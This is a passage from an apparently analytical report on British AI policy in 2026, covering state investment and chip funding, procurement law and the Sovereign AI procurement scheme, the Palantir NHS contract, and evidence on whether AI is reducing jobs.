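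Ineffable Intelligence is an easier case. David Silver, a University College London professor who used to lead a research team at DeepMind, founded it to build AI that discovers new knowledge instead of learning only from human data. A researcher like Silver could raise money almost anywhere, so helping his company stay in London fits the fund's purpose well. Agon also fits, because armed forces have more reason than most buyers to want a domestic supplier. The Agon investment was the fund's first joint deal with NSSIF, the state's national security investor (Wraight, 2026, *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal*).

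### The £1.1bn hardware plan

The fund is buying stakes in chip companies, and in June 2026 the government set out a larger plan to help such companies develop and sell their products.

| Part of the plan | Money |
|---|---|
| A national AI supercomputer, including £400m for specialised chips | £750m |
| A fund for hardware companies, led by Playground Global | Up to £150m |
| Developing and testing new chips | £120m |
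| Skills, including student bursaries and doctoral training | £80m |
| Research on hardware security | £18m |

The supercomputer accounts for about two-thirds of the money and is due to start operating in 2030. It will combine several types of chip, so researchers can try new designs on real work alongside proven ones, and the machine would still be usable if a start-up's chip performed poorly.

Of the £400m for chips, the government promised £150m through an advance market commitment for inference chips, which run finished AI models rather than train new ones. It had set this commitment at £100m in November 2025. The remaining £250m will pay for other specialised hardware. Inference is a sensible choice because companies spend more on it as more people use AI, and new designs have a better chance there than in training, where Nvidia's chips and software are well established.

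Like the promise to buy quantum computers, the commitment gives a young company something to show investors before it has any sales. But the government planned to award the £150m in the summer of 2026, four years before the supercomputer opens. Chip makers release new generations every year or two, so a chip that looked excellent in 2026 could be ordinary by 2030 unless the contract allows the supplier to deliver a newer one.

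The plan does not clearly reserve the chip money for British companies. It describes an opportunity for AI hardware companies "including" British ones, whereas the original £100m was for British start-ups. Even British-designed chips would almost certainly be made abroad, because Britain has no factory that can make the most advanced chips. Playground Global, which will invest the £150m from the state-owned British Business Bank, is an American firm opening its first office outside the US. The plan could strengthen British chip design without making Britain much less dependent on foreign factories or investors.

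Ministers justified the spending partly by the size of the market. The government expected yearly sales of AI chips to reach $1tn in the early 2030s and pointed out that a 5 per cent share would bring Britain $50bn, according to RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026). The $50bn figure is an illustration rather than a forecast. Fractile and Olix, the two start-ups named, had together raised a little over £320m. Nvidia spent $12.9bn on research and development in the year to January 2025, more than eight times the value of the whole British plan.

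### Small sums and weak firms

British AI start-ups raised £6bn in venture capital in 2025. Spread evenly over four years, the fund's £560m would come to £140m a year, about 2 per cent of the 2025 total. Some of that money goes on research and computing. Fractile's November round was nearly as large as the fund. In the week the government published its hardware plan, AMD alone pledged up to £2bn over five years.

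The trade body UKAI made a related complaint that the government's approach was too fragmented. On the day of Healey's Budget, it called for a single plan for AI sovereignty (Woollacott, 2026, *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*). A single plan would at least force ministers to say which of the four aims should come first when they conflict.

The government is not trying to match private investors, and even a modest sum can be decisive if it pays for something they do not provide. A chip company with no customers may gain more from a £150m order than from another £150m of investment. Free computing time can let researchers test an idea before they have anything to show a venture capitalist.

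This defence is weaker when the state buys shares. Companies that can raise hundreds of millions of pounds from CapitalG and others would probably succeed or fail in much the same way without £10m from the state.

If the fund invested in companies that private investors had rejected, however, it would risk supporting weak ones. Ministers might then find it hard to withdraw that support, because closing a "national champion" brings bad publicity. The usual answer is that venture funds expect many of their companies to fail and rely on a few large successes to cover the losses. Investing alongside private firms also gives the government a second opinion on the company and its price.

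The best candidates fall between these extremes and are companies that serious investors already like, but that need computing time, a first customer or a quick visa for a key engineer. Ministers could judge the fund by whether each company did something in Britain that it would not otherwise have done. A rise in the value of its shares would not show this, because the fund may have just joined a good deal that others had arranged.

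### Fast adoption and American models

Reeves's adoption pledge conflicts with her promise to avoid excessive dependence, because the product a firm can adopt fastest is often American. Once the firm's staff have learned to use it and the firm's other software relies on it, switching suppliers becomes expensive.

In September, Mike Bracken, the founder of the Government Digital Service, whose team built the GOV.UK website, warned that Britain risked becoming "dangerously dependent" on a few foreign technology companies. He argued that institutions rarely lose sovereignty in a crisis, but "lose it one reasonable decision at a time", according to Koopman's report.

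A council might buy an American chatbot for its website because it is cheap, then use the same company's software to sort benefit claims because the two work well together. Each choice could be sensible, but after five years its staff may no longer know how to process claims without that company. This danger is probably more likely than a foreign government switching off a model.

The government's own plans show how strongly it is drawn to foreign technology. In October, Narayan said that Britain could not "afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". In the same release, the Treasury welcomed up to £200m of credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to support a new biosecurity laboratory. According to Hazell, Oliver Ilott, a senior technology official, had said in June that he wanted Britain to be the easiest country to deploy overseas models in.

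These positions are compatible if the aim is choice rather than ownership. Refusing the best models would make the laboratory worse at detecting biological threats. Dependence also does little harm when the user can easily replace the product. If a café loses the chatbot that writes its menus, the owner can switch to another that afternoon or write them without one. A hospital would have a much bigger problem if it lost the system that reads its scans.

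A sensible policy would therefore let most firms buy whatever works and concentrate on services that cannot safely be interrupted. Britain could keep backup models ready for these services, including at least one that nobody abroad can withdraw. Cosine, a British company in the Sovereign AI programme, is building a possible candidate, a coding model called Lumen Sovereign. BT, Lloyds, NatWest and BAE Systems are among the institutions helping to shape it.

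Public bodies could check that a backup AI model would work if the main one failed by switching an important service to it for a day each year and recording what broke. They could also insist on contracts that let them take their data and instructions to another supplier. These measures would slow adoption slightly and cost some money, but far less than trying to build a British version of everything.

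## Buying British AI for the NHS and the Ministry of Defence

The government can support British AI companies by buying their products as well as their shares. In the Mais lecture, Reeves said she wanted public procurement to become "a launchpad for scale-ups" (young, fast-growing companies) and not "a cheque for global incumbents". She also promised guidance on how public bodies should use national security exemptions when they buy AI.

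Reeves mentioned only "areas like defence and health", but press reports that month named the National Health Service (NHS) and the Ministry of Defence. Eastern Eye's *UK government pushes NHS and defence to buy British AI tech* reported that ministers would encourage both to buy more British technology, and cited the Treasury minister Lord Livermore. Briefly's *NHS and MoD will be urged to buy British tech* quoted a plan for a "rapid innovation procurement taskforce" that would work outside the usual system and start with defence and health.

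These reports conflated the complaint that the state buys new technology too slowly with the complaint that it buys too little from British firms. Faster decisions would help a British start-up that cannot wait two years for an answer, but they would help its American competitors too. The Ministry of Defence opened a three-month procurement route for software and AI in April 2026, whereas procurement had previously taken 6.5 years on average, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*. The old average presumably includes ships and aircraft, so the gain for software is probably smaller than it looks.

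Ministers had promised to back British bidders, but two weeks after the lecture Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that DSIT, the department responsible for AI, had not formally assessed how far procurement rules let the NHS or the Ministry of Defence support British AI.

### What the law allows

Under the Procurement Act 2023, a public body normally has to advertise contracts above certain values, run a fair competition and publish the result. It also must not discriminate against a "treaty state supplier", a company from a country that has a procurement agreement with the UK. The most important such agreement is the World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement, whose members include the US, the EU and Japan. In return, British companies can bid for public contracts in those places.

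The NHS therefore cannot normally reject an American product or mark it down for being American. It can give marks for "social value", such as apprenticeships or local jobs, but American companies can promise these as easily as British ones.

The Act's national security exemption gives a public body more freedom. The body can set aside some or all of the usual rules for a contract if it considers this necessary for national security, a term the Act deliberately leaves undefined. According to the government's *Guidance* on exempted contracts, the term can include economic security, so a department could use the exemption to protect a payment system the economy depends on, but not to gain an economic advantage. The law firm DWF likewise wrote in *National security meets procurement* that the reasons for an exemption cannot include protecting the economic interests of British companies.

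A buyer that uses the exemption still has a duty to treaty suppliers. To exclude them, it also needs an exception in the relevant trade agreement. The WTO agreement has one for arms, for procurement "indispensable for national security" and for national defence purposes. The buyer has to identify an essential security interest and show that excluding the suppliers is necessary to protect that interest. In practice, it usually has to consider measures that restrict trade less and have good reasons to reject them.

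The Act has a separate exemption for research and development services that are meant to benefit the public. It covers work from basic research to making and testing prototypes, but not goods, building work or the development of manufacturing processes. Public bodies can choose how to award these contracts, but they must still check whether a trade agreement covers the research. They cannot use the exemption to buy the finished product. A buyer that wants both the research and the product can include a research stage in a larger competition, but the Act's ordinary rules then apply to the whole competition.

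### The guidance arrives

On 26 March 2026 the government announced in *British shipbuilding, steel, AI and energy infrastructure to be prioritised* that it would treat these four sectors as critical to national security. A month later Reeves told the Commons that "we have already changed the rules" on all four, according to Westminster Brief's *Government Procurement* (2026). But the guidance she had promised came out seven weeks after that, on 19 June, three months after the lecture, and it explains how to use an exemption that was already in the Act.

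Under the policy, *PPN 025* (2026), departments should identify relevant contracts early, consult a lead department (DSIT for AI) and use the exemption where the evidence justifies it. The policy applies to departments, their agencies and other national public bodies. It does not cover hospital trusts, which run most NHS hospitals, though like other public buyers they "can consider" it.

Under *Guidance to Procurement Policy Note 025* (2026), AI contracts are in scope if they are worth at least £5m and involve AI hardware, essential services such as health and energy, or sensitive personal data. No contract is automatically exempt, and officials must justify each use of the exemption in writing. CSIS, an American think tank, described the March announcement as directing departments to prioritise British suppliers, but the guidance the government eventually published is weaker. It says suppliers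 from close trading partners "will often be well-placed" to meet British needs.

It may still change what departments buy. Officials who look only at short-term cost can now expect to be asked what it would cost if a supplier they depend on later failed or withdrew. The law firm Gowling WLG called this a "more interventionist approach", which seems fair.

On the day it published the guidance, the government also announced £5bn of new contracts for "British founded-firms" since March. The announcement, *Government procurement to prioritise national security*, put total public procurement at about £400bn a year, so £5bn is roughly 5 per cent of three months' spending. The guidance cannot have caused these awards, because they came before it. Without a figure for earlier months, nobody can tell whether British firms were winning more than usual.

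### A hospital contract and a defence contract

Suppose a hospital trust wants to spend £20m on AI that reads chest scans. Several companies already sell such products, so the research exemption does not apply, and American firms can bid. The trust can insist that patient data stay in Britain, that the system keep working if the supplier stops sending updates, and that the trust be able to move its records to another product. Some bidders, whether foreign or British, might fail to meet these requirements, but the trust has to judge all the others on the same terms.

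The trust might instead try to use the national security exemption to invite only British firms, but this would probably be unlawful. It could argue that suddenly losing a foreign system would delay cancer diagnoses. But it would have to show that no milder measure would work, and a backup product or a year's notice of withdrawal probably would.

The answer changes if the product does not exist yet. For example, the health department could pay three small British firms £2m each to develop and test AI that detects a rare lung disease. The research exemption would apply, provided no trade agreement covered the work. But after the trial, any hospital that wanted to use the best of the three would normally have to hold an open competition, which an American company could win.

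Suppose the Ministry of Defence wants £30m of software that combines drone video and radar to identify targets. This is plainly for national defence, so the WTO exception is much easier to use. The ministry could lawfully invite only British bidders if it had evidence of a serious danger, for instance that a foreign government could block updates during a war. It would also need to explain why a lesser safeguard, such as keeping a copy of the source code in Britain, would not be enough.

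But the ministry would struggle to justify excluding foreign firms from a £30m contract for an AI payroll system. The older guidance on exempted contracts treats purchases for "national defence purposes" as a separate category, which might seem to include anything the ministry buys. The June guidance is stricter and requires the purchase to be indispensable for national security. Under either version, the ministry would have to show that the exclusion was necessary.

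### The Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme

The government's main new way of buying British AI is a research scheme. In spring 2026 officials consulted companies on an £80m version with contracts of up to £5m, according to Stotles' *Request for Information*, a copy of the official notice. Healey launched the scheme with up to £100m in funding on 31 August, at a meeting of G20 finance ministers in North Carolina. By December the funding limit had risen to £180m, according to Sovereign AI's *Procurement*.

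It opened with four competitions:

| Competition | Government partner | What companies have to develop | Awards by 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS productivity | Health department | AI that automates routine work, coordinates care or supports decisions | None announced |
| Defence | Ministry of Defence | AI that connects military data with advanced models, including at the front line | Arondite, £3.1m |
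| Computing efficiency | Business department and ARIA, a public research agency | Hardware or software that gets more work out of public supercomputers | Doubleword, £2m |
| Safe AI agents | National Cyber Security Centre | Ways to measure and reduce the risks of AI agents | None announced |

Start-ups and small or medium-sized firms can apply if they are registered in the UK and develop their AI there. According to Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026), contracts range from £250,000 to £10m, and most should be worth £1m to £3m. At an average of £2m, the full £180m would pay for 90 contracts.

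Public buyers often require a minimum turnover or cash reserve, which rules out young companies. The scheme has no such requirement, and it offers some payments upfront to firms that could not otherwise afford to take part. Winners keep the intellectual property they create and can sell it to other customers, though under the terms proposed in spring the government would keep the right to use it. Staff from Sovereign AI and the departments involved judge the applications alongside independent technical experts, using published criteria, according to the launch announcement, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*.

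The first two awards, to Arondite and Doubleword, came on 2 December. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), Arondite will extend Cobalt, its software for coordinating military missions, so that the armed forces can swap AI models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. Doubleword will spend 18 months giving the government access to open-weight models on computers in Britain, and aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. Its project will also use real government work to compare open models with closed ones hosted overseas, according to Wraight's *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (2026).

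Both projects are sensible choices because they make it easier to leave a supplier. But Arondite is a weak example of a company that needed a first customer. The Royal Navy and two other parts of the armed forces already used Cobalt, and the company had tripled its staff to 80 during the year.

The scheme pays for a working demonstration, but selling the product is harder because a department that wants to use it widely will normally have to hold another competition. A start-up could prove that its software saves nurses an hour a day and then wait two years for a hospital to buy it. Departments could reduce this risk by running a single competition for some projects, covering both the research and the purchase of a product that meets a published standard. They would have to let foreign firms compete, but British winners would get a customer as well as a trial.

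### Palantir and the size of the scheme

Even at £180m, the scheme is small compared with single contracts for foreign suppliers. Palantir, an American company that makes software for combining and analysing data, holds the largest of the disputed contracts. In 2023 NHS England gave it a contract to run the Federated Data Platform, which links patient and hospital data across the health service. In December 2025 the Ministry of Defence gave Palantir another contract without a competition, so freedom from the usual rules can also favour a large foreign firm.

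| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| First two awards under the scheme | £5.1m | 18 months for Doubleword's |
| Whole scheme | Up to £180m | Life of the scheme |
| Palantir's defence contract | About £240m | Three years |
| Palantir's NHS contract | Up to £330m | Seven years |
| All public procurement | About £400bn | Every year |

The two Palantir contracts are together worth up to three times as much as the £180m scheme, which is equivalent to about four hours of public procurement spending. The comparison with Palantir is slightly unfair, since Palantir sells finished systems and the scheme pays for prototypes. But Reeves complained about where the state's money goes, and the scheme will barely change that unless larger purchases follow.

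Palantir's NHS contract had a break clause for early 2027, and in June 2026 the government was reviewing the contract under political pressure to use the clause, according to BNN Bloomberg's *UK reviewing Palantir’s NHS contract amid pressure to use break clause* (2026). On 16 November the health minister James Frith told MPs that the contract would run for two more years. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and warned against over-dependence on one supplier, according to Stan's *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (2026).

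Ministers had reportedly concluded that the NHS could not replace Palantir within four months. Tom Hegarty of the campaign group Foxglove objected in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract* (2026) that it did not need to, because the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after it ends. If so, the lack of time was a poor reason to extend the contract. Palantir might have run the platform until 2029 either way, but ending the contract would have committed the NHS to leaving Palantir.

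Campaigners disagreed about how much they had won. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) celebrated a search for British firms to replace Palantir, while Hegarty (2026), in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, stressed that ministers had kept the company on for two more years. Frith wanted more room for British technology but said the search would also be open to foreign companies, as the law would normally require. Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid.

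The NHS plans to start the new competition in the second half of 2027 and expects it to take 18 months. If it starts later than September, it will finish after the present contract ends in March 2029, and hospitals will still have to move to any new supplier. Imperial College London is leading an independent review of the platform, but the final report will come in 2029, too late to influence the design of the competition.

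### Whether the state should prefer British firms

As with quantum computers and chips, the best argument for preferring British suppliers is that somebody has to be the first customer. A hospital considering a new diagnostic tool will want to know where else it has worked, and a start-up with no customers has no examples to give. The state could be the first customer for foreign start-ups too, and patients would benefit just as much, but British taxpayers have more to gain if the company that grows as a result employs people and pays tax in Britain.

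The other main argument is resilience, which is partly a question of price. Suppose a British system costs £24m and an equally good foreign one £20m. If there is a 5 per cent chance of losing the foreign system during the contract, and the disruption would cost £100m, the expected loss is £5m. It would then be worth paying £4m more for the British system, assuming it carries no such risk. But if a £1m backup would cut the cost of disruption to £20m, the expected loss falls to £1m, and the foreign system becomes the cheaper choice at £22m, including the backup and the remaining risk.

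Opponents of a preference for British AI worry more about quality than about price, and in health they are right to. If the NHS buys a British scan reader that misses more tumours than its American rival, the policy harms patients. A preference is much easier to defend in a trial, where doctors can check every result, or between products that perform equally well. It is also safer when it is temporary, because a company that knows the NHS will always choose it has less reason to improve.

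Other governments could retaliate against a preference for British suppliers. Britain has a lot to lose, particularly in defence, where BAE Systems sells more in the US than at home. Supporters of a preference can point to the "Buy American" laws in the US, though the US waives many of these for suppliers from countries in the WTO agreement, including British ones. Small research contracts are unlikely to provoke retaliation, but a British-only competition to replace Palantir might.

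Deciding which companies are British is also a problem. The June announcement counted firms founded in Britain, which, read literally, would include Google's DeepMind. The procurement scheme requires only registration and development work in the UK, so a winner could sell itself to an American company soon after its trial and take its intellectual property with it. The government's right to use the results would limit the loss but would not keep the business in Britain.

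Buyers can avoid much of this difficulty by setting conditions like the hospital trust's instead of specifying a supplier's nationality. These are usually lawful, and they would catch a British company that depends entirely on an American model.

That would not satisfy people who want procurement to build British industry. The economist Mazzucato, in *‘Buy British’ isn’t enough*, welcomed the March reforms as important steps but argued that the government should use its budgets to build productive capacity. techUK, by contrast, saw the danger as going too far, and in *Chancellor chooses tech for growth in her second Mais Lecture* it welcomed Reeves's assurance that sovereignty would not mean self-sufficiency.

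## The claim that AI will not cost jobs overall

Public contracts may create jobs at British AI companies, but most people worry about jobs at the firms that use AI. Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson addressed that worry on Sky News before Reeves's lecture on 17 March. He said that "big shocks" in economic history, such as the industrial revolution, had changed the number and types of jobs, but that "you don't see job losses overall", according to AJ Bell's *UK Chancellor Rachel Reeves prepares to commit to AI drive*. He pointed to official forecasts that the number of jobs would rise over the next five years. He also argued that if AI let a company hire six or seven people instead of ten, the others would have "new opportunities to go to".

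Reeves made no such promise about the total number of jobs. She said there would be "bumps in the road" and that the government would act to make sure working people ended up better off. In January, Kendall had accepted that AI would cost some jobs while creating others, according to The Guardian's *Artificial Intelligence Will Cost Jobs, Admits Liz Kendall* (2026). The three ministers' statements were consistent, since Kendall was talking about particular jobs and Tomlinson about the total. In May, however, six in ten people thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created, and half expected its effects to be worse than a normal recession, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026).

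The official forecasts give little support to Tomlinson's claim. Britain's population is growing, so the number of jobs tends to rise whatever happens to technology. If 4 per cent more people want work and employers create only 3 per cent more jobs, employment and unemployment both go up. A forecast also cannot show what AI does to jobs unless someone compares it with a forecast for the same economy without AI.

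### What the total can hide

The net change in employment is the number of new jobs minus the number lost. The gross loss counts only the jobs that disappear. Suppose AI spreads through a country with a million jobs, and people under 30 hold a quarter of them:

| | Jobs before | Jobs lost | New jobs | Jobs after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 250,000 | 40,000 | 15,000 | 225,000 | −10% |
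| 30 and over | 750,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 | 775,000 | +3% |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

A minister in this country could truthfully say that AI had cost no jobs overall, although young people had lost one job in ten.

Something similar may have happened in the US. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports no statistically significant change in total employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, where AI could do or assist with many of the tasks. But young workers in these occupations lost jobs, while graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time positions. The measured fall in the total was about 1.9 per cent, roughly what the losses among under-30s would produce by themselves. Because under-30s hold about a quarter of these jobs, that implies their employment fell by 7 or 8 per cent. This fall is partly relative, because the researchers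 compared these occupations with healthcare and other in-person services, where young people's employment held up.

The national total can also stay the same while some places lose jobs. If a town loses 5,000 call-centre jobs and a city 200 miles away gains 5,000 software jobs, few of the call-centre staff will get the new jobs. In Britain, the places most at risk may not be the ones that suffered when factories and mines closed. GLA Economics (2026), the research unit of London's regional government, studied the capital's exposure to AI because so many Londoners work in finance, professional services, technology and the creative industries.

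A country can also lose work without anyone losing a job. Tomlinson's imaginary company makes nobody redundant and grows by six or seven people, but it would otherwise have hired three more. If everyone in the country in the table kept their job but worked 5 per cent fewer hours, the loss of paid work would equal that of 50,000 jobs.

Pay can fall by more than the number of jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study of an online freelance marketplace. Four months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, writing jobs there had fallen by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent.

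### The argument that new jobs will replace old ones

Tomlinson's claim depends on three premises: that new technology creates new kinds of work, that cheaper products lead people to buy more of them, and that workers who lose their jobs can move to others.

History supports the premise about new work. In *Generative AI*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Egan (2026) writes that most analysts expect new roles and higher productivity to make up for most of the jobs AI displaces, as happened with earlier technologies. Egan's example of a new role is the "forward-deployed engineer", who fits AI tools into a customer's business. Demand for these engineers has risen sharply since the start of 2023.

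But the industrial revolution is an awkward example for a minister who wants to reassure people. British wages lagged behind output for decades, and handloom weavers' pay collapsed long before their grandchildren could find better work on the railways and in offices.

AI may also differ from earlier machines in being able to do both existing work and the new work that technology creates. Assembly lines could build cars but not sell, insure or repair them, so people got those jobs. Checking the extra software that AI writes should create work for experienced programmers, but companies already use AI to check code too. If AI became cheaper and better than people at most new tasks, the economy could keep creating work without needing many more workers. We can't judge from history how likely that is, because no earlier technology could do such a wide range of tasks.

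The premise about demand holds for some products and fails for others. Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, explained why to Singh (2026) in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*. A freelance researcher, for example, might sell ten reports a year for $10,000 each. AI halves the time each report takes, and competition halves the price. Researchers then have as much work as before if customers buy 20 reports, more if they buy 30, and less if they buy 12.

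Economists call the strength of this response the elasticity of demand. If it is constant at *e*, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^*e* and the amount of human work by 2^(*e* − 1). The work increases by 41 per cent if the elasticity is 1.5 and falls by 29 per cent if it is 0.5.

Car making is the classic case of elastic demand. Assembly lines made cars so much cheaper that the industry employed more people. Payroll is probably the opposite, since a firm with 50 employees needs 50 payslips a month however little they cost. Klein Teeselink said economists know little about which jobs have elastic demand, so nobody can yet say which of these examples is more typical of the work AI does.

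A defender of the claim could reply that a firm that saves money on payroll will spend it on something else, or cut its prices and leave its customers with more to spend. That is a good argument about the total number of jobs, but the new jobs will be in other industries, and the people who used to prepare payslips will have to move to them.

Workers can change jobs most easily when other firms are expanding, and in Britain too few may be. Morgan Stanley surveyed firms that had used AI for at least a year and found that British ones had become 11.5 per cent more productive on average but had cut more jobs than they created, according to Digital Watch's *The UK labour market feels a sharper impact from AI use*. American firms reported similar productivity gains but kept adding staff. The researchers thought that higher costs and taxes had made the effect on British jobs worse. If so, AI's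 effect on jobs depends on the economy as well as the technology.

People who do find new work may be paid less, because the jobs a displaced clerk will find easiest to enter are those where pay is falling. Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey studied hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries and found that postings fell by 6.1 per cent on average in occupations with many tasks exposed to AI, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). Their main finding was that the effect on a job depends on which of its tasks AI takes over. When AI does the hard parts, more people can do what remains, and pay tends to fall. Satellite navigation did this to taxi driving by making knowledge of the streets less valuable. When AI does the easy parts, the job becomes harder, fewer people are qualified, and pay may rise.

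### The figure of 8 million jobs

The think tank IPPR published the best-known British estimate of possible job losses, *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI*, in March 2024. It analysed 22,000 tasks and estimated that generative AI could already affect 11 per cent of them, rising to 59 per cent if companies built it more deeply into their work. It then modelled three scenarios for each stage of adoption.

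| Scenario | Jobs lost at the first stage | Gain in GDP | Jobs lost with deeper use | Gain in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 1.5 million | None | 7.9 million | None |
| Central | 545,000 | 3.1% | 4.4 million | 6.3% |
| Best | None | 4% | None | 13% |

The 7.9 million figure assumes that AI replaces every job at risk and that the economy gains nothing. The best case assumes that AI replaces none of these jobs. IPPR called the scenarios illustrative and used them to argue that government policy could change the outcome. They date from a time when few British firms used AI, and the top figure is an estimate of how many jobs might be at stake rather than how many Britain is likely to lose.

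The scenarios also give no date by which the jobs would go, and the pace of the losses would greatly affect whether people could find other work. Losing 4.4 million jobs evenly over 20 years would mean losing 220,000 a year. Millions of people in Britain change jobs every year and many others retire, so employers could make much of that reduction by not replacing people who leave. Over five years, the losses would be 880,000 a year, and many of the people affected would be leaving the same secretarial, customer service and administrative jobs and competing for the same vacancies. Women would be among the worst affected, because they hold more of these jobs.

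### Firms and occupations exposed to AI

The most detailed British evidence so far comes from a 2025 study by Klein Teeselink. It used millions of job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025, according to PoliticsHome. Klein Teeselink scored each occupation's exposure by the share of its tasks that other researchers estimated AI could do in about half the time. A firm's exposure was the average score of its staff. Klein Teeselink then compared firms with high and low exposure before and after the release of ChatGPT.

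The two groups had followed similar trends until then, but gradually diverged afterwards. Employment in highly exposed firms fell by 4.5 per cent on average, and by 5.8 per cent in junior positions. Egan adds that these firms became 16 percentage points less likely to advertise new vacancies. Nearly all of the difference was in high-wage firms and occupations.

The similar trends before November 2022 make it less likely that exposed firms were already in decline, but they do not rule out another cause that affected these firms at about the same time. For instance, interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, which probably hurt technology companies more than supermarkets. The study also measures what AI could do in each firm, not what the firm used it for.

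Klein Teeselink also suggested to Singh that firms may have stopped hiring because they don't know whether they will need the staff in a few years. If so, AI would still be the reason for the missing jobs, but it would not yet be doing the work. Some of the jobs could then come back if AI turned out to be less capable than employers feared.

Two other studies used vacancies instead of employment. Egan ranked occupations by exposure to AI and compared new online job advertisements with those of mid-2022. Golo Henseke and colleagues estimated how many vacancies there would have been in exposed occupations if the pattern from before ChatGPT had continued.

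| Study | Result | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Klein Teeselink | Employment down 4.5% in highly exposed firms, and junior positions down 5.8% | Interest rates; caution about the future |
| Egan | New vacancies down almost 40% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, more than twice the fall in the least exposed | The end of a hiring boom |
| Henseke and colleagues | Vacancies in exposed occupations 5.5% lower by mid-2025 than the earlier pattern implied | Taxes on employment |

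Egan's 40 per cent is the most dramatic figure but the weakest evidence about AI. Firms were hiring unusually fast in mid-2022 as the economy recovered from the pandemic, and the occupations that expand most in a boom often shrink most afterwards. Egan acknowledges that the result is only a correlation and that the ONS data behind it are experimental.

The timing raises a similar doubt about AI's role. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Iscenko and Millet's finding that job advertisements in highly exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. AI cannot have caused the first part of that fall. Advertisements for junior and senior jobs also fell at about the same rate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI mainly replaces beginners. But the same review cites a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, which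 found that firms that had adopted AI employed fewer junior staff relative to senior staff, mainly because they hired fewer juniors.

IFOW, a British institute that studies the future of work, cautioned that Henseke's estimate does not allow for changes to National Insurance, a tax on wages. In April 2025 the rate for employers rose from 13.8 to 15 per cent, and they began paying it on earnings above £5,000 a year instead of £9,100. That added about £750 to the yearly cost of employing someone on £20,000 (3.7 per cent of their pay) and about £1,230 for someone on £60,000 (2 per cent).

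The National Insurance rise therefore increased the cost of low-paid jobs most in proportion to pay, while Klein Teeselink found the effect of AI exposure in high-paid jobs. The rise is a good explanation for weak hiring in general, but it doesn't explain the gap between exposed and unexposed firms well. It may also have hidden part of AI's effect by reducing hiring in the less exposed jobs that researchers use for comparison.

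None of these studies measures the effect on total employment. If exposed firms shrink by 4.5 per cent compared with other firms, some of the workers may have moved to those other firms. National studies in Denmark and the US have found no clear link between AI and total employment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Young people and first jobs

In the lecture, Reeves called youth unemployment of "over sixteen percent" far too high. That is roughly one in six of the 16- to 24-year-olds who have or want a job. She mentioned it when discussing welfare and training and did not link it to AI.

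AI probably accounts for only a small part of this rate. Many young people look for work in shops, pubs and restaurants, where AI does little of the work. The minimum wage for 18- to 20-year-olds rose by 16 per cent in April 2025, which gave these employers a reason to hire fewer of them. Young people also suffer most in almost any slowdown, because stopping recruitment is cheaper for firms than dismissing staff. Egan concludes that AI is more likely to be worsening the problem than to be its only cause.

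The case that AI is costing jobs is stronger for graduate jobs in areas such as software, finance and law, where beginners do much of the routine work that AI does well. Egan cites American research that found a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations, while experienced workers in the same occupations were largely unaffected. But the youth unemployment rate does not distinguish a law graduate who can't find a training place from a school-leaver who can't find bar work. A better measure would record, by subject, how many of each year's graduates had found a graduate job a year later, and at what pay.

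Klein Teeselink told Singh that fewer junior jobs today could also mean fewer experts later. A junior analyst who spends two years collecting data learns which figures to distrust. If AI collects the data, the employer saves a salary, but nobody learns to judge the AI's work. Firms have little reason to fix this, because each can hope to recruit people its competitors trained.

By late June 2026, 9.4 per cent of British job advertisements on the recruitment site Indeed mentioned AI, up from about 2 per cent in 2023, according to The Decoder's *UK's job market is splitting in two as AI demand surges*. Over the same period, hiring fell in many kinds of office work. The rise in mentions of AI is some evidence that AI is creating new work, but it overstates the number of new jobs, because it can include existing jobs, such as an accountant's, that now require experience with chatbots.

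### What employers say about staffing

Most employers report that AI has not changed how many people they employ.

| Survey | Who answered | Reported effect on staff numbers |
|---|---|---|
| ONS, June 2026 | UK businesses using AI to improve their operations | 63% no change, 6% a decrease, 1% an increase |
| British Chambers of Commerce, early 2026 | Small and medium-sized UK firms using AI | 95% no effect over the past year |
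| Yotzov and colleagues, 2026 | Executives in the UK, US, Germany and Australia | About 90% no effect over three years |

The Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel, a regular survey of finance chiefs, found in January 2026 that AI had made no material difference to staff numbers at most firms over the previous three years, according to the ONS.

The government's AI adoption survey gives indirect support to the claim that AI will not cost jobs overall, because only about a quarter of adopters had seen their costs fall. Wages are one of the largest costs in most service businesses, so few adopters are likely to have used AI to make deep cuts in staff. But smaller savings from leaving a post empty might not have shown up in a firm's total costs.

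These surveys are good evidence that AI had not caused mass redundancies by the middle of 2026. They are much worse at detecting jobs that firms never created. Tomlinson's company, which hires six people instead of ten, could truthfully report that its workforce had grown. The headline figures also count firms, not jobs, so a bank that cuts 2,000 posts counts the same as a design studio that cuts one. Managers may also give the wrong reason for a change. Some will credit AI for cuts caused by weak sales, because it sounds better to investors.

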